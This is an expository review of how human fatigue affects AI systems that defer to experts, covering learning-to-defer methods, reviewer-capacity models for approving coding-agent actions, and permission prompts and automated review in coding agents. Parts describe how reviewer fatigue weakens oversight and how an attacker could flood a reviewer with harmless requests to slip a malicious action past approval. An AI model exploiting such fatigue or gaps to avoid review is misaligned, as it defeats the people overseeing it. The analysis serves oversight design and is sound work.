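Boredom could reverse the answer to the two-task example. Suppose an operator who sits idle during the easy task succeeds at the hard one with probability 0.80, while an operator who has just done the easy task succeeds with probability 0.90. Handing over both tasks gives 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, while saving the operator for the hard task gives 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70. The system should then hand over some tasks that it could do nearly as well itself, to keep the operator attentive.

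### Which fatigue curves the evidence supports

For most monitoring tasks, the evidence favours a gradual decline in performance, possibly levelling off, with some recovery after breaks. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reanalysed data from 617 people and found that detection fell roughly in a straight line. For experts who set their own pace, it is also realistic to model performance as constant for at least a couple of hours. There is little support for a sudden, permanent drop after a fixed number of tasks, as in the drone model.

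The shape determines which requests are worth saving the operator for. For example, an operator might start a shift of eight requests with a success rate of 0.95.

- If reliability drops only after the tenth task, none of the eight requests costs anything later, and the system can hand over all of them.
- If reliability falls in a straight line to 0.60 over ten tasks, each request lowers it by 0.035. Handing over the first request then costs up to 7 × 0.035, or about 0.25 expected successes, over the remaining seven.
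- If reliability levels off, early requests cost the most. With a success rate of 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.8^k after k tasks, the first request lowers the rate by 0.05, while an eleventh would lower it by only 0.005.

If the effect of fatigue levels off, the system should be selective about requests while the operator is fresh and can make them more readily later, provided that the tired operator is still better than the machine. If breaks help, the counter should fall during idle time so that the planner accounts for the benefit of waiting or scheduling a rest. The model also needs separate rates for misses and false alarms wherever their consequences differ, since one rate can rise while the other falls.

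People also differ in how they tire. In the reanalysis of 617 people, detection fell more steeply among those whose executive control (the ability to keep attention on a goal despite distractions) also declined. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress, motivation and a tendency to mind-wander among the other sources of variation. Mou and colleagues identified nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the attention checks. A curve for the average operator would miss these individual declines, so a system that depends on a few people has reason to track each one's results.

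## Learning from data when to defer to a tiring expert

In the fatigue models described so far, a designer specifies how the operator tires. A system can instead use records of past cases to learn when to defer, if the records include the correct answers and the expert's answers. Research on this approach, known as learning to defer, mostly deals with classification, in which the machine and the expert each try to assign a case to the right category.

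### The standard objective and its optimal rule

A learning-to-defer system has two parts. A classifier proposes a category for each case, and a rejector determines whether to use that proposal or ask the expert. Let d(x) be 1 if the system defers case x and 0 if it decides the case itself. Training aims to minimise the average, over all cases, of

[1 − d(x)] × (1 if the classifier is wrong) + d(x) × (1 if the expert is wrong).

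The best classifier picks the most probable category. Let m(x) be the probability that this category is correct, and h(x) the probability that the expert is right about case x. The best rejector then defers whenever

h(x) ≥ m(x).

This is the basic deferral rule for an expert who always answers, applied to each case separately. For example, an expert may classify 90% of all images correctly but only 60% of blurred ones. If the classifier gets 70% of blurred images right, the system should leave those to the classifier and defer others. The expert may also know things that are missing from the data, so h(x) can be higher than any classifier could achieve.

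Some versions add a penalty for using the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed penalty β to every deferral, on top of the penalty for any error the expert makes. If β is 0.05 and the penalty for an error is 1, the system should defer only when the expert is at least 5 percentage points more likely to be right than the classifier.

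A neural network cannot learn this rule by counting errors. It learns through small changes to its parameters, and most small changes alter no decision at all, so the error count gives no hint of which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived a substitute loss that changes smoothly. Their network has one output for each category and an extra one for "defer", and the outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. The loss for each training case is

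−log p(correct category) − (1 if the expert was right) × log p(defer).

The first term rewards the network for favouring the correct category. The second rewards it for favouring deferral, but only in cases that the expert got right. Suppose a case has three possible categories, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these four numbers, so they are 0.33, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest output, so the system defers, as the optimal rule requires. If the expert were right half the time, the first category would have the largest output and the system would decide for itself.

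This standard version assumes that the expert does not change. The 2024 paper on loss functions defines an expert as "a fixed predictor", which fits another computer program better than a person who tires during a shift. Suppose that an expert is right 95% of the time in the first half of a session and 65% in the second, while the classifier is right 85% of the time throughout. The expert's average is 80%, so a system that uses only the average never defers and gets 85% of cases right. A system that deferred only in the first half would get 90% right.

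### FALCON: a fatigue curve and a workload counter

A method called FALCON, published in April 2026, makes the expert's accuracy depend on n, the number of cases they have handled in the session. Accuracy first rises as the expert settles in:

w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n_peak)².

After the peak it declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

w(n) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + e^(s(n − n_half))).

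Here n_half is the point at which half the decline has happened, and s sets how steep the decline is. Suppose an expert works through 100 cases, starting at an accuracy of 0.80, peaking at 0.95 after 5 cases and then declining towards 0.50, with n_half = 50 and s = 0.09. Accuracy is then about 0.92 after 20 cases, 0.73 after 50 and 0.53 after 80. It falls faster in the middle of the session than at either end, whereas in the drone model it drops once, at a threshold.

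FALCON treats the session as a Markov decision process. The state contains the current case and the number of cases the expert has handled so far. For each case, the system can defer to the expert or use its classifier, and it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Each deferral adds 1 to the expert's case count, so the system can learn that deferring now lowers the expert's accuracy later.

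As a rough calculation, suppose the expert follows the curve above without the warm-up, and the classifier's chance of being right varies evenly from 30% to 100% across the 100 cases. A system that defers whenever the expert is currently more likely to be right than the classifier would hand over about 68 cases and get about 83 of the 100 right. A system that defers only when the classifier's chance is below 68% would hand over about 54 and get about 86 right. The first system does worse because, as in the two-task example, it tires the expert on easy cases.

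The designer also sets an upper and a lower limit on how much the system uses the expert, which makes this a constrained MDP. The upper limit protects scarce expert time, and the lower one keeps the expert involved. During training, each limit has a multiplier. If the system defers too often, the upper limit's multiplier rises and adds a larger penalty to each deferral, until only the more valuable ones are worth making. If it defers too rarely, the lower limit's multiplier rises and adds a larger bonus for deferring.

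The system learns its policy by reinforcement learning, through trial and error over many simulated sessions. After each batch, the proximal policy optimisation algorithm raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Each session uses a new fatigue curve drawn from a set range, so the policy has to work for experts who tire at different rates.

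The published training procedure gives the policy the case and the counter, but not whether the expert's earlier answers were right, so after 40 cases the policy cannot distinguish a robust expert from a fragile one. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per case, so a correct answer 100 cases later counts for 37% as much as one now. Since fatigue does its harm late in the session, the policy probably defers to the expert too often early on.

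### How FALCON performed

FALCON's developers tested it on four sets of images: CIFAR-100 (everyday objects in 100 categories), Chaoyang (colon tissue), MiceBone (microscope images of collagen fibres) and Flickr10K (photographs labelled by emotion). Sessions lasted 200 cases for CIFAR-100 and 100 cases for the others. They compared FALCON with four other methods, including the standard approach and two designed to adapt to unfamiliar experts.

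A deferral system's accuracy depends on its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself. The main score is therefore the average accuracy over coverage levels from 0% to 100%.

| Images | FALCON | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Chaoyang | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Flickr10K | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| MiceBone | 86.1% | 84.6% |

FALCON's developers report that it also outperformed the competing methods at each level of coverage. At 100% coverage the classifier handles every case, and on CIFAR-100 it is right 65% of the time. The competing method that trains its classifier and rejector in two stages did relatively well at high coverage but was worse than the others at low coverage, where the expert handles most cases and tires most.

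Further tests on CIFAR-100 varied how fast the expert tired. When every method was trained on the expert's specific fatigue curve, FALCON's lead over the best competitor was 0.8 percentage points for an expert whose accuracy stayed above 80%, 3.8 points for normal fatigue and 5.0 points for rapid fatigue. When the methods were not retrained for these experts, the leads were 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points. With the expert who stayed accurate, mixing human and machine decisions did no better than using just one of them.

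The developers also gave the standard method the same kind of memory as FALCON, but not its reinforcement learning. The memory improved results when the system deferred rarely and worsened them when it deferred often. The system therefore has to learn how much each deferral worsens later results, as well as remember the session.

The simulated experts in these tests tire according to the formula that FALCON assumes. Even the tests without retraining change only the formula's parameters, so they provide little evidence about experts whose accuracy depends on breaks, boredom or the difficulty of the cases. The simulated experts' accuracy also falls steeply. On Flickr10K, it drops from a peak of 80–100% towards a floor of 30–40%, whereas the screening records from Norway and England show a far smaller, slow change or none.

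One test used a curve measured on people. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The developers applied this decline to a simulated expert on the colon-tissue images, and FALCON again did better than the competing methods. This curve has no warm-up, so the test differs somewhat from the others. But the individual answers were still simulated, and a decline in spotting cancers on film may not carry over to sorting tissue into four categories.

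### EDA-L2D: following the expert's record

Mou and colleagues take a different approach in a method called EDA-L2D (Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer). It assumes no formula for fatigue. The expert's chance of being right about a case can vary in any way with t, the case's position in the session, and the optimal rule becomes

defer case x at time t if h(x, t) ≥ m(x).

The classifier's side of the comparison does not depend on t because the task stays the same. A change in the expert's accuracy matters only if it reverses the comparison. For example, an expert whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% should still be given a case that the classifier has only an 80% chance of getting right.

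Mou and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, so it can learn that the expert is usually weak around the 40th case. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. At each step it receives the current case and a record of whether the expert's last known answer was right, so it can adjust if the expert is having a worse day than usual.

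During training, the recurrent network receives feedback at every step on whether the expert was right. In use, the expert answers only the deferred cases, so the system has no result for the others and keeps the last known one until the next deferral.

### Feedback only on deferred cases

This gap in the feedback can keep the system from deferring again after the expert recovers. Suppose an expert's accuracy falls to 60% before lunch and recovers to 90% afterwards, while the classifier's stays at 80%. A system that stopped deferring before lunch receives no data showing the recovery. Over the next 100 cases, it gets about ten fewer right than if it had deferred them all to the expert.

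Occasional checks help, but they are slow to give a clear result. An expert who is 90% accurate would get five cases in a row right 59% of the time, but one who is 60% accurate would still do so 8% of the time. If the system defers one case in 20 as a check, it needs 100 cases to collect five answers, and the session is over by then. Deferring one case in five collects them in 25 cases, but while the expert is still at 60%, each check lowers the chance of a correct answer on that case by 20 percentage points.

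Even a deferred case may not give usable feedback. The true diagnosis may take weeks to arrive, and if the expert's answer is recorded as correct, their mistakes never show up. An expert can also make a run of mistakes because the system has sent them hard cases, rather than because they are tired.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, describe a system that learns while it works, even as experts come and go. For each case, it either assigns a category itself or defers to an available expert, then finds out only whether that choice was right. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but with a small probability γ it picks at random from all the categories and available experts, and uses the result to correct its scores. With ten categories, two available experts and γ = 0.12, it tries each option at least 1% of the time.

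Regret is how much worse the system does than the best single rule of its type, chosen with hindsight. Total regret after T cases provably grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on regret per case shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many cases. Under a more favourable condition, total regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the regret per case takes four times as many cases.

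Neither result guarantees much within one shift. The rules are also linear (each score is a weighted sum of the case's features), so the guarantee is of little use if no linear rule does well. In the example with ten categories, five in six of the random choices assign a category without regard to the case. This may be acceptable when sorting photographs, but a hospital would want to limit the random choices to extra referrals to an expert.

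### Three experiments with drifting experts

Mou and colleagues compared both versions of EDA-L2D with a standard system that ignores time. Their first experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories. For 10,000 of these images, an earlier project had recorded the answers of 2,571 online workers, each of whom labelled 200 images in order. The researchers turned three workers' records into accuracy curves with 50 steps. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Annotator 1004 had a brief lapse, with accuracy as low as 15%, and annotator 54 declined more gradually in the second half before partly recovering.

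| System accuracy | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| One output per step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Both versions of EDA-L2D improved accuracy for all three annotators because they deferred more when the annotator was accurate and less when the annotator was not. But feedback on the annotator's answers contributed very little. Most of the improvement came from what the network had learned about timing in training, such as when annotator 454's accuracy was likely to drop.

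The three workers are also unusual. The researchers chose them from the only 18 workers, out of 2,571, who lost more than 10 percentage points between the halves of their session. Those 18 include the nine mentioned earlier. Annotator 454 passed only six of ten attention checks, below the project's threshold of 75%, so this worker looks more like someone who stopped paying attention than a diligent expert who tired.

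The second experiment used CheXpert, a set of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a given finding gets a higher score than one without it. With a separate model for each weekday, EDA-L2D raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 in a general radiology setting and from 0.77 to 0.81 in an emergency department. When a single model covered the whole week in the emergency department, the version with one output per step reached 0.80 and the recurrent network reached 0.795.

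The accuracy curve for this simulated radiologist came from a study of more than 117,000 trainee reports that measured how closely each draft matched the final version, which is only an indirect sign of diagnostic accuracy. Mou and colleagues rescaled the curve to the range of accuracy that individual radiologists had shown on CheXpert, but the drift was then too small to change the deferral decision over the week. They amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and describe the result as a stress test. The need to amplify the drift suggests that a system that ignores time may do about as well for a radiologist with a more ordinary decline.

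In the third experiment, the task was to sort about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, other offensive language and neither, in sessions of ten. The researchers invented three experts. The first expert's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the second's followed a warm-up and fatigue curve based on FALCON's, and the third's rose with practice from 65% to about 94%. The recurrent network raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points for the declining expert, 1.3 for the one who warmed up and then tired, and 0.9 for the one who improved. With the improving expert, the system learned to defer more as the session went on, which it could not have done with a model of fatigue alone.

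### Late, wrong and missing feedback

In further tests with the CIFAR-10 annotators, feedback on deferred cases helped most with annotator 454, raising accuracy by 0.36 percentage points over the same network without feedback. The standard error was 0.21, so even this effect is uncertain. The benefit fell to 0.15 points when feedback arrived only every ten steps. It fell less when 30% of the feedback was wrong (to 0.27 points) or when the system saw only a quarter of it (to 0.25 points). Delay does more harm because the expert has changed by the time the feedback arrives, whereas the network can average out occasional errors. For the other two annotators, the benefit was below 0.05 points in every condition.

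Feedback helped more when the expert behaved unexpectedly. In one test, the expert's accuracy dropped by 15 percentage points for five steps, which had not happened in training. Feedback then added 0.58 points for annotator 454, 0.39 for annotator 1004 and 0.20 for annotator 54. The network still lost much of its advantage over the standard system. For annotator 1004, the advantage fell from 2.15 points to 0.74 because the network kept deferring to an expert who was usually reliable at that stage.

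The recurrent network also had trouble with sessions longer than those in training. Over ten extra steps, with annotator 54 performing 10 percentage points below their last known level, it did 1.6 points worse than the standard system. The simpler version reused its last "defer" output and stayed ahead of the standard system in all of these tests. A designer who knows the expert's usual pattern therefore gains little from the recurrent network, and a designer who doesn't know the pattern cannot rely on the network to learn it quickly.

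### Whether deferring causes the fatigue

In FALCON, the expert's fatigue counter rises only when the expert handles a case. As in the drone model, it never falls, even during a long gap between deferrals. In the EDA-L2D experiments, the expert's accuracy depends only on a case's position in the session, so an expert who has answered 5 of the first 30 cases is as tired as one who has answered all 30.

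In the training data, deferring a case to the expert does not make the expert less accurate on later ones. EDA-L2D therefore cannot learn to save the expert for harder cases, and the best it can do is compare the expert with the classifier case by case. Ignoring the effect of deferral would be correct if people tired only with time or from work outside the system. But the CIFAR-10 curves come from workers who labelled every image in their session, and annotator 454 might have stayed accurate much longer if given only a third of them.

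A model could account for both fatigue from deferred cases and fatigue over the day by including the number of cases handled and the time since the session began. It could then use the expert's recent results to correct its estimate of their accuracy, in case they tire faster or more slowly than predicted. To fit such a model, researchers would need sessions in which the number of deferred cases varied independently of the time of day, so that they could separate the two effects.

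Such a model would also need to account for how hard each case is. FALCON adds the same amount to the counter for every case, although its developers acknowledge that harder cases probably tire people more. Since a deferral system hands over the cases that are hard for its classifier, an expert working with one could tire faster than if they read an ordinary mix of cases.

### Simulated experts and real answers

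Both methods need far more data on experts than existing records provide. Standard training requires an expert's answer to every training case, although some variants need fewer. For CIFAR-10 that means 50,000 answers from a person whose accuracy changes in a known way, whereas each online worker gave 200. The researchers therefore generated the answers at random, using the curve to set the chance that each was correct. The original purpose of learning to defer was to learn which cases an expert is good at. The system cannot do that here, because at any given step the simulated expert is equally likely to get any case right.

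Mou and colleagues ran one test that replayed the three annotators' 200 recorded answers instead of simulating them. The recurrent network's advantage over the standard system was 3.8 percentage points for annotator 454 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 points for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 points for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). These results are close to the simulated ones, so the assumption that all images are equally hard made little difference here.

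However, the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers. The network had never seen the test images, but it had learned when in the session this person would make mistakes. In practice, a system would have to predict a new session from earlier ones, and annotator 1004's lapse might come at a different time or not at all. The replay also gives no evidence that tracking the expert's record helps, because the network did about equally well without feedback.

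A replay cannot show how people respond to the system either. The workers answered without knowing that a machine would take some of the images, and they saw both easy and hard images. Mou and colleagues state that they have not validated the method with real clinicians or moderators, and FALCON's developers also leave live use to future work. A fair test would randomly assign working sessions to a time-aware system or a standard one, and compare the final decisions with a reference that does not depend on the expert's answers.

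Such a test would have to record how often each expert was right and when. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use these records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for the deferral decision. They also point out that the system takes over more cases when it classes the expert as unreliable, which reduces human oversight if the classifier is wrong, so experts should be able to override the system.

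## How many requests a human reviewer can take

An AI system that can hand cases to a human controls its escalation rate, the share of cases it hands over. If reviewing is tiring, a higher rate can make the human less reliable and, beyond some point, let more errors through. FALCON learns to account for this when it classifies images. Anyone who decides how often an AI agent should ask for approval faces the same problem.

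### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects the actions of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands. The reviewer's reliability, h, is the probability that they stop a dangerous action that reaches them. At the ℓ-th review it is

h(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews, half of them at the 50th review, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

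Turan applied this formula to 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A guard program scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It escalates actions that score at or above a threshold and lets the others run. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard scores it below the threshold or if a tired reviewer approves it.

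| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, a review never increases the risk from the action being reviewed, because even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, and none are stopped without a review. But each review makes the reviewer less reliable on later requests. Suppose a session is long enough to wear the reviewer down to the minimum. One extra request at the start moves every later request back by one place, which lowers reliability by 0.02 for 40 of them, a total of 0.8. The extra request is worthwhile only if its action is more than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the actions in those later requests.

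The result also depends on the order of the requests. If the guard could collect all the actions and present the riskiest first, the least risky would come last and delay no others, so escalating everything would again be the best policy. But an agent that needs an answer before its next step cannot wait for the guard to collect and sort the actions.

An escalation threshold based only on the penalties for errors does not account for reviewer fatigue. Turan sets the penalty for allowing an action that should be blocked at 50, and the penalty for escalating it at 1, the same as for a false alarm. With a perfect reviewer, escalation is worthwhile for any otherwise safe action with more than a 2% chance that it should be blocked. Because his guard separates hard cases poorly, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to escalate almost everything. But if the reviewer stops only one dangerous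 action in five, escalating such an action reduces the expected penalty by 10 instead of 50, and the break-even chance rises to 10%.

### What the model assumes

As Turan says, the best rate is below 100% because of the fatigue curve he assumed. He did not measure any human reviewers, and he calls for a study that would fit the curve to real people. The curve also leaves out recovery from fatigue, so 50 reviews have the same modelled effect whether they take an hour or a month.

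The labels are also uncertain because one person made them. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions in a cautious role, a pragmatic role and a role that was strict about compliance. Agreement between the three sets of labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. These differences come from changing a language model's prompt, so they are at best a rough guide to differences between people.

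The table counts every dangerous action equally, although 52 of the 83 only needed someone's approval. A guard designed to stop the other 31 might have a different best rate.

Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. A guard that escalates 88% of routine actions sends the reviewer 44 of 50 harmless actions. With C = 25, the reviewer then approves the malicious one 40% of the time. With a guard that escalates 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions. But the simulation appears to assume that the guard always escalates the malicious action, and a guard that escalates less often is more likely to let it run without review.

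### Sharing the cases among several people

Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without tiring. With several reviewers, the system also has to decide who gets which case.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for teams that review possible fraud. One model estimates the probability that each expert would judge a given case correctly. It can learn from ordinary records, in which only one expert has judged each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding any expert's limit for that batch. A weighted version can penalise missed frauds more heavily than false alarms.

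The system should consider the whole batch before assigning cases, because sending each case to the best available person can waste that person's time on cases someone else would handle almost as well. Suppose Ana is right about case 1 with probability 0.95 and about case 2 with probability 0.90, Ben's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, and each can take one case. If case 1 comes first and goes to Ana, Ben gets case 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana raises it to 1.80.

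Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts and six combinations of alert rate and error costs. They report that it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, apparently relative to a method that assigns cases one at a time. DeCCaF was significantly better than that method in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, where false alarms cost very little, the model ranked the analysts' chances of being right no better than guessing.

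In these tests, the classifier handled a fixed share of about a tenth of the alerts and the analysts handled the rest. The gains therefore come from matching cases to people, and the tests do not show how many cases to escalate. The simulated analysts also work as well on their last case as on their first. DeCCaF treats capacity as a fixed limit set by someone else, whereas in Turan's model a reviewer's reliability declines gradually once the load exceeds capacity.

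Alves and colleagues point out that the best analysts may receive the hardest cases and so look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining.

### A finite team when the model gets worse

A daily limit is too crude if cases arrive continuously and people are waiting for answers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models the experts' workload as a queue. Each new task has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system either decides the task itself or adds it to the queue. The model's error rate also shifts at random between a normal state and one or more degraded states, for example when fraudsters change their methods. The aim is to choose which tasks to escalate, for each queue length and state, to minimise the total loss from errors, reviews and delay.

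The best policy escalates a task when

expected cost of an automated decision ≥ review fee + shadow price.

The shadow price is the increase in total future cost when the queue grows by one task. It rises as the queue gets longer, so the risk threshold rises too, and the system decides more tasks itself when the experts are busy.

In the simulation, an automated decision on a task with risk score s carries an average loss of 50s² in the normal state and 100s² in the degraded one, and a review carries a loss of 2. With a shadow price of zero, the system would escalate tasks with a risk score above 0.20 in the normal state and above 0.14 in the degraded one. A shadow price of 10.5 would raise these thresholds to 0.50 and 0.35.

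When a model degrades, each automated decision becomes riskier, which favours escalation, but more escalations are also expected later, which raises the shadow price and discourages escalation now. Wang and Rachev prove that the escalation threshold falls if the increase in risk is always at least as large as the increase in the shadow price. Their simulation does not clearly meet this condition, because the degraded state adds no cost at a risk score of zero, but the thresholds they computed still fall.

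They also show that no policy can stop the queue from growing without limit if the tasks that must go to a human arrive, on average, faster than the team can handle them. Suppose an organisation forbids automated decisions above a certain risk, so that at least 5 tasks a minute need a human when the model is working normally and 9 when it is degraded. If the model is degraded 20% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8 a minute. A team that can handle 7.5 a minute will fall behind while the model is degraded but catch up after it recovers. If the minimums were 7 and 10, the average would be 7.6, and the queue would keep growing unless the organisation broke its own rule or hired more people.

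Wang and Rachev's simulation doesn't reliably show how much a changing threshold reduces cost. They report an average cost of 58.37 for a fixed threshold, 27.00 for one that responds only to the queue, and 26.05 for the optimal policy. They say they tuned the fixed threshold, but its average queue of 0.22 tasks implies that it escalated fewer than 3% of tasks. The published parameters imply that a fixed threshold of 0.3 would escalate 42% of tasks and cost about 23, less than the supposedly optimal policy. This removes the evidence for the claimed 55% reduction in cost, though it doesn't affect the proofs.

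In Wang and Rachev's model, the experts never make mistakes, however long the queue. They name fatigue as a topic for future work, and accounting for it could change their advice to send more tasks to people when the AI degrades. If the extra load pushed the experts past their capacity, some of those tasks might be safer with the degraded AI.

### What users of coding agents do

Coding agents provide the first large body of data on people who receive many requests from an AI system. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic puts the share of these prompts that users accept at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

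Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands.

Users who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9% with experience, according to a repost of the study, The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). These users seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening, although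 some may just have changed a default setting they never wanted.

Outside researchers have studied a slower kind of review, in which maintainers of public software projects examine pull requests (proposed sets of changes) written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews between January and July 2025. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

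Yu and colleagues think that habit explains the fewer comments and more approvals better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But most comments point out problems, so better code would have the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and cannot rule out that the agents improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the comments reviewers did write were about as informative as before, with no decline in four measures of their content, including how specific they were and whether they asked for a change.

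### Why the approval rate is not enough

An approval rate mixes the quality of the proposals with the care of the reviewer. Three very different situations produce the same 97%:

| Reviewer | Bad proposals | Share of bad ones rejected | Share of good ones rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% |
| Rejects at random | 10% | 3% | 3% | 97% |

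Anthropic infers from the 97% that many users click through prompts by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. However, careful users would also reject plans more often than single commands, because a plan involves many choices on which people can reasonably differ, while most single commands are routine.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need proposals they know to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

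This supports the idea that reliability falls as requests accumulate, but these testers were far less reliable than Turan assumed. His reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, whereas the testers began at about 17%. If that figure held for ordinary users, even fresh reviewers would let about five in six dangerous commands through.

This result may overstate the problem. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result to justify making automated approval the default. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the difference between early and late prompts could partly reflect who was still working after 50. And without knowing what share of harmless commands the testers rejected, we can't tell whether testers at later prompts were less able to spot danger or just less inclined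 to say no.

Even so, the experiment shows that an approval rate tells us little about safety. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, the catches would be only 0.014% of all prompts. Nearly all of the 3% that users reject would be harmless commands they did not want for some other reason.

### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest remedy is to stop asking about actions that cannot do much damage. In its automatic mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, and it also edits files inside the project because the user can undo the changes. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from everything it could harm, removes the need for many other prompts. Exceptions like these work well when the designer chooses them carefully, but tired users tend to choose broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python script, which can do almost anything.

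Grouping actions into one request also reduces the number of requests. With C = 25 in Turan's model, a reviewer who checks 60 actions one by one has an average reliability of 0.79. If the agent presents them in 12 groups of five, the reviewer never reaches capacity. Grouping is better as long as the reviewer notices a dangerous action within a group at least 79% of the time. Approving a plan in advance is a form of grouping, but the agent may later take steps that were not in the plan.

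A risk threshold saves the reviewer's attention for the requests that need it, and it can rise as the workload grows. Its value depends on how accurate the risk scores are. To catch every dangerous action, Turan's guard had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. If the threshold rises with the queue, an attacker could also flood the reviewer with harmless requests until a malicious action no longer needs approval. Some actions should therefore never run automatically, whatever the load. Claude Code's automatic mode treats sending code or secrets to an outside destination this way.

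The fourth remedy is to have another AI system review the action first. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason for doing this at Cursor, another maker of coding agents: people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a separate reviewer agent in OpenAI's Codex as well.

In Claude Code, a fast filter checks each action that the fixed rules do not already allow, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day would trigger about one false alarm instead of 17. When the system blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed, and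 the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

A designer could instead send everything the filter flags to a person. To match the two-stage system, which catches 83% of dangerous actions, that person would have to recognise 0.83 / 0.934, or about 89%, of the dangerous actions among the flags. The paid testers recognised a far smaller share, although they were looking at different commands.

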